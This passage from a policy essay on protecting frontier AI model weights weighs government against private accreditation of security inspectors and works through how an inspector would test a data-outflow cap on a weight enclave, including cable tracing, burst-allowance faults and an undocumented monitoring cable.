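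The federal government has a smaller role. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary review of advanced models before release, as PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* explains. The review covers the models, not the buildings and networks that hold them.

### Whether the government should accredit

The best argument for government accreditation is that private inspectors don't know enough about the attackers. At SL5, the adversary is a leading intelligence service, and much of what is known about its methods is classified. Nuclear units benefit from that knowledge because the Defense Intelligence Agency assesses foreign threats to nuclear weapon systems every year and examines suppliers of critical parts. The National Security Agency also helps find weaknesses in the weapons' software and hardware. A private auditor could certify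 a device that these agencies know is compromised.

Government accreditors also wouldn't depend on the company for their next contract, and they could apply the same standard to every developer. A company under government accreditation might more easily get help that is normally unavailable to private firms, such as encryption devices certified for classified use.

One argument against government accreditation is that it could be too slow. The SL5 task force wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, and waiting for accreditation could take longer. Officials who know secure buildings well may also know little about accelerators. Federal policy changes quickly, while a secure data centre takes years to plan and build. Trump revoked his predecessor's AI order in January 2025, then created the voluntary review 17 months later.

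Government inspection doesn't guarantee quality either. The National Security Agency's inspector general found lapses in the agency's two-person rule years after the Snowden leak. A government office that held inspection reports on every developer would also be a very attractive target, because the reports would list each company's weaknesses. Some customers, particularly foreign governments, might worry that accreditation gave US agencies a way into the models.

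These objections are stronger against making the government the only inspector than against giving it any role. The Energy Department's arrangement suggests a division of work in which the company would run its controls and certify them day to day, and independent inspectors would test them. Government specialists would supply threat information, try to break in and receive the results of failed tests. At SL5, self-certification alone is too weak, because the person signing has the most to lose from a bad result. Until a government office takes on the specialists' role, private inspectors can test controls that need no classified knowledge, such as an outflow cap.

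### Inspecting an outflow cap

Suppose an inspector visits the example company, whose one weight enclave has its outgoing data capped at 50 kilobits a second. Stealing the compressed model at that rate would take 231 days. The inspector can check the cap without access to the real weights.

| What the inspector wants to know | What she asks for | What she tests | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
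| Is the rate low enough? | The calculation behind the cap and a list of models in the enclave | Repeats the calculation for the smallest model worth stealing | An unlisted model, or a theft time below the company's target |
| Does the cap cover every exit? | A diagram of all cables leaving the enclave | Traces the cables by hand and tries to send data through each | Any exit that bypasses the limiter |
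| Does it stop an administrator? | The limiter's design and firmware record | Sends random data for an hour with full administrator rights | More than 22.5 megabytes arriving outside |
| What happens when it breaks? | Maintenance records | Cuts the limiter's power, then switches to the spare | Unlimited traffic, or two lines that each allow the full rate at once |
| Who can raise it? | Every increase in the past year, with approvers | Tries to raise it from one person's account | The attempt succeeds, or an increase has no record |
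| What leaves by courier? | Records of drives bought, written and delivered | Counts the remaining blank drives | A drive that nobody can account for |

The test data should be random so that equipment along the way can't compress it and the amount that arrives equals the amount that crossed the line.

A one-hour test can miss a fault that lets a rate limiter save up unused allowance. If the allowance never expired, an enclave that had sent almost nothing for 231 days could release the whole compressed model in one burst. The inspector should therefore ask the company to leave the line idle for a weekend and then measure how much it will send at once. A limiter with this fault would let through about 1 gigabyte after 48 idle hours.

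Suppose the main line passes every test, but the inspector finds a cable that isn't on the diagram. A contractor installed it 40 days earlier to monitor the cooling system, and it carries 10 megabits a second. Someone could send the compressed model through it in about 28 hours, which is enough time for 34 copies since it was installed. The rating is unsatisfactory even though the limiter works. The company should disconnect the cable, search its traffic records and assume that the weights may have leaked unless the records show otherwise. An outdated label on a disconnected cable would be a minor finding to correct by an agreed date.

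If a nuclear unit failed an inspection, a senior official outside its service would hear about it within 24 hours. AI companies have no obvious equivalent, since an unprotected cable might not count as a reportable incident in Illinois without proof that anyone reached the weights. The company could write the same deadline into the inspector's contract and have the result sent straight to the independent board committee that the White House accord calls for.

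Annual visits are too rare to be the only check. If an unprotected exit appeared at a random time, it would stay open for an average of six months before the next inspection, or about two weeks if the company ran the same tests monthly. The inspector should therefore also check that the company's own tests work. With the board committee's permission, she could add a harmless extra connection and see whether staff find it at their next monthly check.
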